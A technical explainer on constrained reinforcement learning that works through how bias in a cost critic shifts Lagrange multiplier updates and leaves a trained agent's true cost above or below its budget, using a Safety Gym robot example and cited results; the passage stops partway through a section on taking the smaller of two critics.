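# Cost Critic Estimation Bias and Its Effect on Lagrange Multiplier Updates

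## Constrained reinforcement learning, cost critics and the Lagrange multiplier

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or the use of a scarce resource. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost within a limit. A common method multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. The training algorithm raises the multiplier when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost falls below it.

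An action's future costs aren't known in advance, so many of these algorithms also train a cost critic, a neural network that predicts them. Critics make systematic errors as well as random ones. Underestimating cost can leave the Lagrange multiplier too low and keep the agent permanently above the cost limit, while overestimating it can make the agent give up reward without becoming any safer.

### Reward, cost and budget

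At each time step t the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and lands in a new state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much. J_r(π) denotes the expected return of a policy π.

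A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c at every step and a budget d. The problem is to find a policy π that maximises the expected cumulative reward J_r(π) while keeping the expected cumulative cost J_c(π) ≤ d. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) trace the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and point out that the best policy may have to randomise. For example, if the budget is 25 and two ways of doing the task cost 40 and 10, choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected cost of 25, which uses the budget exactly, as neither does alone.

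*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives two reasons for setting a budget rather than deducting a fixed penalty for each unsafe act. First, the designer can't know before training which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces the right behaviour does not account for safety during training.

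Their benchmark, Safety Gym, serves as a running example. A simulated robot drives to a series of goals across a floor dotted with hazards. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps. The cost is 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on any other. The budget is 25 per episode, so the robot may have an unsafe interaction on one step in forty, on average. The example uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99 for both reward and cost. This is a common choice, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) lists it for all six algorithms in its comparison. The critic therefore discounts future cost, although the budget counts all 1,000 steps in full.

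### The Lagrangian and the dual update

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The bracket is the excess over the budget, and λ ≥ 0 is the reward deducted for each unit of excess. With λ fixed, λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step, provided that rewards and costs use the same discounting. The method is popular largely because almost any existing algorithm can use this modified reward.

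λ is difficult to choose. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight tasks with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each value. The value that just met a given budget varied with both the task and the budget. On a goal-reaching task much like the running example, agents with an automatically adjusted multiplier earned an average return of about 23 under a budget of 25, but less than 7 under a budget of 10.

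Since nobody can read the right λ off the problem, the algorithm searches for it during training, with the dual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d))

Here Ĵ_c is an estimate of the current policy's expected cost and η is a small step size. λ rises in proportion to the excess when the estimate is above the budget, and drops when the estimate is below it. The maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost.

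The rule comes from the dual problem. For each λ, let g(λ) be the largest value of L that any policy can reach. The slope of g is d − J_c, with J_c measured at that best policy, so a step downhill on g adds η(J_c − d) to λ. Minimising g solves the original problem whenever the two problems have the same optimal value. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, report a proof that this holds for CMDPs under mild assumptions. In practice, the algorithm improves the policy a little before each small adjustment to λ, rather than finding the best policy for each λ. Spoor and colleagues note that Borkar's classical convergence result requires the policy and the critics to move on a faster timescale than the multiplier.

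*CSPO* (2026) describes λ as accumulating constraint violation over the iterations. If we ignore the floor at zero, its value after k updates is its starting value plus η times the sum of all past differences Ĵ_c − d between the estimated cost and the budget. λ stops changing only when Ĵ_c equals d, or when λ is already zero and Ĵ_c is below d. Both conditions depend on the estimated cost, not the true cost.

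With reasonably accurate cost estimates, the method works roughly as intended. Ray and colleagues compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, with a version that adds an adaptive multiplier. Averaged over 18 environments, the multiplier reduced the excess cost over the budget to 2.6% of plain PPO's. Return fell to 24% of plain PPO's, a large drop, though some of it is unavoidable under the constraint.

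### The cost critic

The critic comes in two forms. The action-value Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted future cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The state-value V_c(s) is the average of Q_c(s, a) over the actions the policy might take in s. Reward has its own counterparts, Q_r and V_r. The difference

A_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − V_c(s)

is the cost advantage. It is positive when an action costs more than the policy's average in that state, and negative when it costs less. A textbook by Bista (2026), *Reinforcement Learning*, spells out how the sign works: training should make an action likelier if its reward advantage is positive, and less likely if its cost advantage is positive. Algorithms that work with advantages combine the two as A_r − λA_c.

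One could train the critic by waiting for each episode to end and adding up the costs that followed each action. Such sums are noisy, since they reflect every chance event in the rest of the episode. The usual alternative is a one-step target:

y = c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

The first term of the target is the cost the agent has just incurred, and the second is the critic's own prediction for the next state s′ and the next action a′. Training a critic on its own predictions is called bootstrapping. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) trains the critic by reducing the squared difference between Q_c(s, a) and this target. The critic first learns that the step into a hazard is costly, then that the step before it leads somewhere costly, and so on back towards the start of the episode. Errors in Q_c(s′, a′) spread backwards in the same way.

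The data for this can be on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO gathers a batch of experience with the current policy, learns from it and throws it away. Spoor and colleagues used batches of 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of the running example. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from the actions of other policies, including earlier versions of the current one. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, the two off-policy methods most common in this literature, keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. A typical buffer holds a million steps, or a thousand episodes of the running example, and a typical sample contains 256 steps.

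Replay is attractive for safety because, as Ray and colleagues observe, standard algorithms without a buffer must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. Much of the data in the buffer comes from earlier policies, but this is less of a problem for the one-step target, because the cost and next state depend only on s and a, regardless of which policy chose a, and the algorithm samples a′ from the current policy. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024) writes the target explicitly as an average over the current policy's next actions.

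Old data is harder to use for the multiplier, because the budget applies to the current policy's cost. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports preliminary experiments that updated the multipliers very frequently using large numbers of samples, many from earlier policies. The multipliers overshot badly and did not settle easily. Data from the current policy avoids this problem, but a small sample gives a noisy estimate and a large one takes time to collect.

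### Two uses for one estimate

A cost estimate enters the algorithm twice. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, set out the standard off-policy version with both uses side by side. The policy step minimises the average, over states from the replay buffer, of

−Q_r(s, π(s)) + λQ_c(s, π(s))

where π(s) is the action the policy picks in s. The multiplier step minimises the average, over the same kind of sample, of

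λ(d − Q_c(s, π(s)))

A gradient descent step on the second expression raises λ whenever the average predicted cost exceeds d, so this is the same dual update, with the critic's average prediction as Ĵ_c. Other implementations use the first expression and estimate Ĵ_c from observed costs in finished episodes.

The policy step depends on the differences in predicted cost between actions, while the dual update depends on their average under the policy. Adding 5 to every predicted cost leaves the best action in each state unchanged for a given λ, but shifts the comparison with the budget by 5 at every update. Other errors affect only the policy step. If the policy takes two actions equally often and the critic swaps their costs, the average and the dual update are still correct, but the policy step pushes towards the wrong action.

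### One policy step and one dual update

Suppose that in the running example λ = 1 and η = 0.035, the starting multiplier and step size that Spoor and colleagues use. The robot reaches a point where it can either go straight and clip a hazard or take a detour. It currently does each half the time. The critics are accurate.

Going straight has a cost of 1 on this step, and the cost critic predicts 2.00 from the next state, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.00 = 2.98. The detour has a cost of 0 on this step, and the critic predicts 1.00 from the next state, so its target is 0 + 0.99 × 1.00 = 0.99. In this example, the reward critic predicts 10.0 for going straight and 7.6 for the detour.

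| | Straight on | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward, Q_r | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| Predicted cost, Q_c | 2.98 | 0.99 |
| Reward advantage, A_r | +1.200 | −1.200 |
| Cost advantage, A_c | +0.995 | −0.995 |
| A_r − λA_c at λ = 1 | +0.205 | −0.205 |
| A_r − λA_c at λ = 1.525 | −0.317 | +0.317 |

Going straight yields 2.4 more reward and 1.99 more cost, or about 1.21 units of reward per unit of cost. This ratio is above the current Lagrange multiplier of 1, so the policy step makes going straight more likely.

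Now the dual update. Over a batch of 20 episodes the robot spends 800 of its 20,000 steps in unsafe interactions, an average of 40 per episode. Take that average as an accurate estimate of the policy's expected cost. The excess is 15, and

λ ← max(0, 1 + 0.035 × (40 − 25)) = 1.525

The Lagrange multiplier now exceeds 1.21, which reverses the ranking of the two actions even though their predictions have not changed. The next policy step therefore favours the detour.

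Say the average cost then drops to 22 per episode and stays there. Each update lowers λ by 0.035 × 3 = 0.105, so after four updates λ is 1.105, low enough that going straight is again the better choice. Cost then rises, and λ rises after it. Such swings are a familiar problem with Lagrangian methods even when every estimate is right. Bista describes the trade-off in choosing the step size: violations persist if the multiplier reacts too slowly, and the policy becomes overcautious if it reacts too strongly. If every decision in the task resembled this one, the swings would centre on a λ of about 1.21, where the two routes are equally good for the robot and some mixture of them has an average cost of exactly 25.

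## How an error in the cost estimate changes the multiplier and the final policy

If the estimated cost Ĵ_c in the dual update is consistently too low, the multiplier settles at a value that leaves the true cost above the budget, and further training does not correct this. An error that affects only the policy step can be harmless or can make the budget impossible to meet, depending mainly on whether it changes the ranking of the actions.

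### Bias relative to what?

A biased estimate differs on average from the quantity it is meant to estimate. For a cost critic, that quantity could be any of at least three things.

The usual reference for judging a cost estimate is the current policy's discounted future cost, which anyone with access to the environment can check. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran the current policy for 100 test episodes, averaged the discounted costs and compared the result with the critic's prediction. A prediction below this average is an underestimate. Underestimates can come from minimising over noisy predictions or from rare costs.

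The budget, however, usually limits the undiscounted cost of an episode, and relative to that figure even a perfect critic is wrong.

The third candidate is an average over states in the replay buffer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) describes earlier work that used the critic's mean prediction over these states as the dual signal. Suppose an exact critic predicts an expected future cost of 2 in the states that the current policy visits and 4 in states near hazards that only earlier policies visited. If the buffer holds equal numbers of both, the mean prediction is 3, which is 50% too high for the current policy. If the policy has recently become riskier, the mean is too low.

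An error in the cost estimate affects the multiplier through b = Ĵ_c − J_c, the difference between the estimate and the quantity that the budget limits, whatever the source of the error.

### Level errors and ranking errors

Wu and colleagues point out that a reward critic's estimates can be far from the true values and still improve the policy if they rank the actions correctly. A cost critic that drives the dual update must also estimate the cost itself accurately, because the update compares that estimate with an absolute threshold.

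The two requirements correspond to two parts of the critic's error. In a state s, let e(s, a) be the predicted cost of action a minus its true cost, and let ē(s) be the average of e(s, a) over the actions that the policy takes there. The average ē(s) is a level error. It shifts the predicted V_c(s), and therefore the dual signal, but cancels out of the cost advantage. The remainder, e(s, a) − ē(s), averages to zero under the policy, so it distorts the advantages without changing the dual signal. It is a ranking error if it makes the lower-cost of two actions appear to have the higher cost. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) uses the same cancellation for softmax policies, which turn scores into probabilities. Adding the same term to every action's score in a state doesn't change the probabilities.

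An error of scale, in which the critic multiplies every cost by a factor κ, changes both the level of the costs and the size of the differences between actions. The order of the costs stays the same, but the trade-off between cost and reward changes. At the crossing in the running example, going straight gains about 1.21 reward per unit of extra cost. With κ = 0.5, the gain appears to be about 2.41 per unit. At λ = 1.525, the detour is the better choice under accurate cost estimates, but going straight appears better when the estimates are halved.

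### Where the dual update comes to rest

A positive λ comes to rest only when Ĵ_c = d. Substituting Ĵ_c = J_c + b gives the true cost at that point:

J_c = d − b

For an error of scale, Ĵ_c = κJ_c, and the same step gives

J_c = d/κ

With a budget of 25, the results are:

| Error in the dual signal | Estimated cost at rest | True cost at rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| b = −5 | 25 | 30 |
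| b = +5 | 25 | 20 |
| κ = 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| κ = 1.25 | 25 | 20 |

The step size η appears in neither formula, so a smaller step or a longer run brings the algorithm closer to the resting point but doesn't close the gap between that point and the budget. An algorithm with a constant bias b behaves exactly like an accurate one with a budget of d − b, since J_c + b − d equals J_c − (d − b). Any convergence guarantee for the accurate algorithm therefore still holds, but for a budget of d − b instead of d. The training log doesn't show the error either, because the estimated cost is 25 in every row of the table.

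Overestimation is safe but can greatly reduce return. A dual signal that is 15 too high has the same effect as cutting the budget from 25 to 10, which reduced the return of Spoor and colleagues' agents by more than two-thirds.

### Steps in the wrong direction, and a multiplier of zero

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the true cost is 30 and the estimate is 20, so b = −10. Starting from λ = 1 with η = 0.035, an accurate estimate would raise λ to 1 + 0.035 × 5 = 1.175, but the biased estimate lowers it to 1 − 0.035 × 5 = 0.825. The update therefore reduces the penalty on cost even though the policy exceeds the limit.

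Wu and colleagues single out the case in which the true cost and its estimate lie on opposite sides of the budget. With b = −10, this happens when the true cost is between 25 and 35. The updates then move λ in the wrong direction, which pushes the true cost up until it reaches 35. Above 35, the estimate also exceeds the budget, so λ rises, though by less than it should.

Small steps in the multiplier limit the harm from a single bad estimate. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider what would happen if the algorithm instead picked the exact best multiplier for the current policy. For a fixed policy with cost c and budget d, the dual objective is λ(d − c), which is linear in λ. Its minimum between 0 and a cap λ_max is at 0 when c is below the budget and at λ_max when c is above it. Even with exact estimates, the multiplier therefore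 jumps between 0 and λ_max as the cost crosses the budget. With inexact estimates, an underestimate just large enough to put the estimated cost below the budget would change the multiplier from λ_max to 0.

The gradual update can also bring λ to zero if the estimate stays below the budget even for a policy that ignores cost. Suppose the policy that maximises reward alone has a true cost of 60. With κ = 0.5, its estimated cost is 30, which is over the budget, so λ stays positive and the true cost settles at 50. With κ = 0.4, the estimate is at most 24, so λ falls by at least 0.035 per update, drops from 1 to 0 within 29 updates and stays there. The objective then no longer penalises cost, and the agent incurs a true cost of 60 while the estimate is 24. In general, the constraint stops affecting the policy when the estimate understates the unconstrained policy's cost by at least the amount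 by which that cost exceeds the budget.

Overestimation can make the agent too cautious. With b = +5, the true cost must fall to 20 for the estimate to meet the limit of 25. If the safest possible policy has a cost of 22, the estimate never drops below 27 and λ grows without bound. The agent ends up minimising cost with little regard for reward, although policies with a cost of 25 would have satisfied the constraint.

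### A biased critic in the policy step only

Now suppose Ĵ_c comes from accurate observations of episode costs, so that only the policy step uses the critic. A positive λ can then stay constant only when the true cost is 25, and the outcome depends on whether any value of λ brings the policy to that cost.

An error that adds the same amount to every predicted cost makes no difference, since it cancels out of the advantages. An error that multiplies every predicted cost by κ changes the policy's objective to Q_r − λκQ_c, so the effective penalty is κλ. If every decision resembled the crossing, λ would need to be about 1.21 with an accurate critic and about 2.41 with a critic that halves all costs. The dual update reaches the higher value without any correction to the critic, because it keeps raising λ as long as the true cost exceeds 25. In general, a scale error makes the multiplier settle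 at 1/κ times the value it would reach with an accurate critic, and the final policy is the same.

However, the error changes the course of training. The effective penalty is w = κλ, and each update changes it by κη(J_c − d), so the error acts like a change in the step size. With κ = 0.5, the penalty responds half as fast, and the agent spends longer over budget during training. With κ = 2, it responds twice as fast, which can cause larger swings in cost.

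The inflated λ can also affect other parts of an algorithm that depend on it. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues compared two learning rates for the policy at fixed values of λ in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A rate of 0.0006 worked better at λ = 1, and 0.0003 worked better at λ = 5, so they reduce the policy's learning rate as λ grows. When λ is large only because the critic's cost estimates are too small, the product κλ and the objective are unchanged, so the lower rate only slows learning.

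A cap can stop λ from absorbing the error. Suppose λ_max = 10 and κ = 0.1. The crossing now requires λ ≈ 12.1, but the effective penalty can't exceed 0.1 × 10 = 1, so going straight remains the better choice and the cost stays over budget. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that the optimal multiplier is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is the margin by which some policy can stay below the budget and rewards lie between 0 and 1. They set the cap at twice that bound, so the multiplier needed to offset any κ of 0.5 or more would fit under it.

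Changing the multiplier cannot correct a critic that ranks the actions' costs in the wrong order. Suppose the critic swaps the two costs at the crossing, predicting 0.99 for going straight and 2.98 for the detour. Going straight now appears better on both reward and cost, and its apparent advantage over the detour grows with λ. When the robot hits the hazard, the true cost rises and the dual update raises λ, which makes the policy favour going straight even more strongly.

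Such errors break the constraint only if they are common enough. For example, an episode might have a cost budget of 25 and 20 crossings, at each of which going straight costs 2 and the detour costs nothing. If the critic swaps the costs at five crossings, the robot always goes straight there, for a cost of 10. λ then rises until the robot takes enough detours at the other 15 to keep their cost to 15, which brings the total to 25. But if the shortcuts at those 15 were the more rewarding ones, the robot could have earned more reward within the same budget by taking the detours at the five instead. If the critic swaps the costs at 13 crossings, these alone cost 26, so λ keeps rising without ever bringing the total down to 25.

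When the policy step and the dual update use the same critic, its errors affect both. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels* calls the bias "doubly important" in this case, and in its experiments the bias was large enough to keep the agent from learning safe policies. The multiplier is then a poor guide to safety. With κ = 0.5 in both updates, the true cost settles at 50. If holding the cost at 50 would take λ = 0.7 with an accurate critic, λ settles at 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 with the biased one. This is higher than the 1.21 of an accurate run, even though the true cost is twice as high.

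### Noise and the floor at zero

Random errors in the dual signal that average to zero cancel over many updates, as long as λ stays well above zero. When λ is near zero, they do not cancel, because the maximum in the update shortens any downward step that would make λ negative but leaves upward steps unchanged.

Suppose that λ = 0 and the true cost is 22, below the limit of 25. Without noise, λ would stay at 0. With noise that makes the estimate 27 or 17 with equal probability, an estimate of 27 raises λ to 0.035 × 2 = 0.07, while an estimate of 17 gives −0.28, which is clipped to 0. If the true cost stayed at 22, λ would average about 0.075 in the long run, which would penalize the policy even though it already satisfies the constraint.

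Once λ has stopped drifting, clipping must raise it on average by as much as the estimates lower it, so the average true cost lies below the budget. The gap is the average amount that clipping adds per update, divided by η. Clipping that adds 0.035 per update acts like a bias of b = +1. A cap on λ has the opposite effect because noise near the cap pushes λ down, so the average cost ends up above the budget.

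*Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) gives a condition under which this bias vanishes in a related update. The quantity before clipping must be at least δ from zero, and the noise must never move it by more than δ/2. In the running example, noise of ±5 moves λ by 0.175, so a distance of 0.35 is enough. At λ ≈ 1.21, the floor has no effect. The bias arises with constraints that barely matter, and it usually makes the policy slightly too conservative.

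Averaging the measurements before they reach the multiplier also helps. *Equilibrium bias and convergence in augmented primal--dual dynamics with sampled constraints* (2026) studies methods in which the multiplier signal is a nonlinear function of the measured constraint. Feeding in raw samples can lead to a stable but incorrect equilibrium. If the raw samples are replaced with a recursive estimate, which each new sample updates a little, the error vanishes over time.

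### When the assumptions fail

The formulas d − b and d/κ assume that training converges and that the error is the same for every policy, but either assumption may fail.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats the dual update as a control system. Because λ accumulates past constraint violations, the update is a form of integral control, which tends to oscillate. In one of the paper's robot tasks, the cost and λ oscillated a quarter of a cycle out of phase, so λ was still rising after the cost had started to fall.

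Part of the derivation survives such swings. If λ never touches zero, adding up K updates gives

average Ĵ_c = d + (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK)

where λ_0 and λ_K are the first and last multipliers. For example, if λ goes from 1 to 3 over 1,000 updates, the last term is 2/35, or about 0.06. The average true cost is therefore close to d − b even without convergence, provided λ stays bounded. The final policy, which is the one that people normally deploy, can be anywhere in the swing.

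An average can also hide violations. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, in which episodes below the budget offset episodes above it, from hard violation, which adds up only the excesses. If the budget is 25 and the expected cost alternates between 15 and 35, the soft violation after 1,000 episodes is zero, while the hard violation is 5,000. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for the same reason, many convergence proofs cover only a mixture policy. Using a mixture policy requires storing every policy from training and drawing one at random each time, and any one of them may be well over the budget.

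If the bias changes with the policy, there may be several resting points or none. Suppose the critic's underestimate grows as the policy becomes less safe:

| True cost | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | 23 | 25 | 26 | 25 | 23 |

The estimate equals the budget at true costs of 30 and 40. The point at 30 is stable. If the cost drifts up to 35, the estimate exceeds the budget, so λ rises and the cost comes back down. The point at 40 is unstable. A policy with a cost of 45 has an estimated cost of 23, so λ falls and the cost rises further. Two runs of the same algorithm can therefore end differently depending on where they started, one with a modest violation and the other with no effective constraint. The critic's error could plausibly vary with the true cost in this way, because each change in λ changes the policy, which changes the states and actions on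 which the critic has to be accurate.

### What finite-time theory assumes and guarantees

Finite-time theory bounds the effect of an estimation error of a given size after a set number of updates. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* analyses an algorithm that approximates the policy step but uses the exact cost value in the dual update. In its main result for approximate policy steps, the average reward gap and the average violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, down to a floor that depends on the errors in the policy step.

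*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact value with a learned estimate of the average cost per step, separate from the critic. The critic is a weighted sum of fixed features. Both bounds contain a term √ε_app, where ε_app is the converged critic's mean squared error for the worst policy. More data does not reduce this term. The multiplier update doesn't use the critic's predictions, so the critic's error affects the result through the policy step.

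Zaccaria and colleagues allow errors in the dual update too. They assume that, at every iteration, the estimated action values and the estimated cost of the policy each have an expected absolute error of at most δ_est. The error may be systematic and of either sign. After many iterations the estimation error can still contribute up to

2(ξ + 1)δ_est

to the average violation. Their proof shows where this comes from: the dual update accounts for 2δ_est and the policy step for 2ξδ_est. The resting-point formula gives a violation of δ_est when the dual signal is always too low by that amount, so the dual part of the bound is within a factor of two of a case that really occurs.

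The corresponding term in the reward bound is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ξ). With γ = 0.99, ξ = 1 and δ_est = 0.1, the violation term is 0.4 and the reward term is 40, while the discounted reward can't exceed 100. The reward guarantee is therefore very loose unless the estimates are very accurate. Zaccaria and colleagues also note that their guarantees hold on average over the iterations, not for the final policy.

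Lu and colleagues let δ_t bound the error in the dual step at update t. For the ordinary update, their bound on the distance from the optimal dual value includes a term proportional to the average of all the δ_t, so this term does not shrink with more updates if δ_t is constant. They then add a penalty (μ/2)λ², which shrinks λ slightly at every update and makes the influence of an old error decay geometrically, by a factor of 1 − βμ/2 per update, where β is the dual step size.

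This removes the effect of temporary errors but not persistent ones. If δ_t always equals δ, the geometric series still adds up to 2δ/μ, which is large when μ is small. The penalty also moves the resting point to Ĵ_c = d + μλ, slightly above the budget. In the algorithm that Lu and colleagues analyse, the cost value is exact, and δ_t arises because the policy has not fully adapted to the latest λ. Small dual steps keep that lag small, but they don't correct a critic whose estimate is always 5 too low.

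Yu and colleagues bound the error of the final policy for their smoother version of the dual update, in problems small enough to store the policy as a table. Errors in the policy step and in the dual update enter the bound separately, and each is multiplied by 1/(1 − q), where q measures how strongly the policy and the multiplier react to each other and must be below 1. At q = 0.5 the factor is 2, and at q = 0.9 it is 10. Regularising the multiplier more strongly can lower q by making the multiplier respond less to each change in the estimated cost.

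## Underestimation from minimising a noisy cost critic

A cost critic whose errors average to zero can still underestimate the cost of the actions the policy takes, because the policy favours actions with low predicted costs and some of those predictions are low only by mistake. Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states. Researchers have measured this underestimation in several algorithms, but whether it causes constraint violations depends partly on how the algorithm updates λ.

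### The lower of two noisy predictions

Suppose that two actions both have a true cost of 2. The critic's prediction for each is 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, independently and with equal probability, so each prediction is right on average. If the policy takes the action with the lower predicted cost, there are four equally likely cases:

| Prediction for action A | Prediction for action B | Lower prediction |
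|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The lower prediction averages 1.75, although the chosen action always costs 2. The bias is −0.25, and it comes entirely from the choice.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the mirror image of this effect for rewards. They studied Q-learning, an algorithm whose target contains the highest predicted value among the next actions, and showed that this maximum is too high on average. For n equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the average excess is

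ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

and the target multiplies it by γ. The same formula gives the shortfall when an algorithm minimises cost. With ε = 0.5, it is 0.17 for two actions and 0.33 for five, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The bias is largest when the actions are equally good, and it disappears when their costs differ too much for the errors to change which one looks lower. At the crossing in the running example, the two costs are 2.98 and 0.99, so with errors of ±0.5, picking the one that looks lower adds no bias. Thrun and Schwartz expected the effect to be strong in fine-grained navigation, where many small movements lead to equally good places, and weak in games, where few moves are good. A robot steering across an open floor is much closer to the navigation case.

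### How bootstrapping enlarges the bias

If the lowest prediction at the next state is 0.25 too low, the one-step target is 0.99 × 0.25 ≈ 0.25 too low as well. The critic learns this target, and the state before that inherits the error and adds a new one. When the same thing happens at every state, the bias after k rounds of updates is

−0.25 × (γ + γ² + … + γᵏ)

With γ = 0.99, the bias is about −2.4 after 10 rounds and −15.7 after 100, and it levels off at −24.75. For comparison, a robot that has an unsafe interaction on one step in forty, spread evenly over time, has a discounted cost of about 0.025/0.01 = 2.5. A bias of −24.75 would put the robot's predicted cost at about −22, even though real costs are never negative.

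A bias near −25 is therefore an idealised figure, towards the upper end of what the argument allows. It requires the best actions to tie in every state and the errors to be independent. A neural network tends to make similar errors for similar actions, and choosing between two predictions with the same error creates no bias. Errors that are always exactly ±0.5 also produce a larger bias than errors spread evenly over that range, for which the limit is −16.5. But more tied actions increase the bias, to −33 for five actions with evenly spread errors.

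Much smaller errors still matter because they add up across steps. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that a bootstrapped prediction equals the discounted sum of future rewards minus the discounted sum of the errors left over at each step. The same holds for costs, so an average shortfall of only 0.01 per step lowers the prediction by 1, or 40% of the robot's discounted cost of 2.5.

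Thrun and Schwartz saw this kind of build-up in a simulated robot that received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision. With one type of neural network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. Even with the best method, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98.

### The bias grows with the multiplier

A Lagrangian policy doesn't minimise cost alone. It picks actions with a high Q_r − λQ_c, so λ determines how much the cost errors influence the choice. Suppose two actions tie in both true reward and true cost, and all four predictions have independent errors of ±0.5. The average error in the predicted cost of the chosen action is then:

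| λ | Average error in predicted cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 1 | −0.19 |
| 2 | −0.25 |

At λ = 0 the policy ignores cost, so it does not favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. At λ = 2 the cost errors always outweigh the reward errors, and the bias is again the full −0.25. The underestimation is thus worst when λ is high, after the policy has been over its cost budget for a long time. If the critic's estimate is also used to update λ, the bias slows the rise of λ just when the agent needs a larger penalty.

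This dependence on λ also limits the damage. An underestimate that comes only from the policy's choices can hold the true cost above the budget by the amount of the bias at the final λ, but it can't keep λ at zero indefinitely while the true cost is over budget. At λ = 0, the bias fades as the critic learns from new targets, so the estimate rises towards the true cost and λ starts to rise again. If λ stays at zero while the true cost is over budget, there must be some other error, such as one that remains when the policy ignores cost.

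### Why a gradual policy step has the same effect

Algorithms such as SAC and TD3 compute their target using the action the current policy picks at the next state, without searching for the action with the lowest predicted cost. But because the policy is trained using the critic's predictions, it still tends to pick actions with low predicted cost.

Suppose small changes in steering do not affect a robot's true cost, but an error makes the critic's prediction slope up or down by 1 per unit of steering, with equal probability. The policy step moves the steering by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. In either case, the prediction falls by 0.1 while the true cost stays the same, so an error that averaged zero before the step averages −0.1 after it.

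Fujimoto and colleagues proved a general version for rewards, and Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, adapted it to costs. Start from one policy and take two small steps of equal size. One step lowers the predicted cost as fast as possible and leads to policy A. The other lowers the true cost as fast as possible and leads to policy B. Then

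predicted cost of A ≤ predicted cost of B ≤ true cost of B ≤ true cost of A

The left-hand inequality holds because A took the best direction according to the predictions, and the right-hand one because B took the best direction in reality. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not, on average, overestimate the cost of B. This is true of a critic with zero-mean errors but not of one that already overestimates costs by 1, in which case the policy step might only shrink the overestimate.

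The result gives the direction of the bias but not its size. It holds only for steps whose sole objective is to lower cost, which is why Gao and colleagues apply it to periods when the agent is violating the constraint. For a Lagrangian step, the same inequalities imply that the predicted Q_r − λQ_c is too high, but the cause could be overestimated reward rather than underestimated cost.

When a cost critic underestimates the cost of an action, the policy takes that action more often, so the low prediction enters the targets of earlier states. Underestimation by a reward critic mostly stays out of later targets, because the policy avoids the underestimated action. Taking the action also partly corrects the cost critic's error, since the agent observes the real cost. In an off-policy algorithm this correction can be slow, because a new episode of 1,000 steps makes up only 0.1% of a buffer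 of a million.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't correct underestimated costs by trying the actions, because it learns from a fixed dataset. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) applies the minimisation argument to this setting and adds that a dataset collected by other policies can itself lead to underestimated costs.

### Taking the smaller of two critics

TD3 reduces overestimation of reward by training two critics and using the smaller of their predictions in the target. SAC implementations commonly do the same. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that this can make the predicted reward too low, because the policy avoids underestimated actions.

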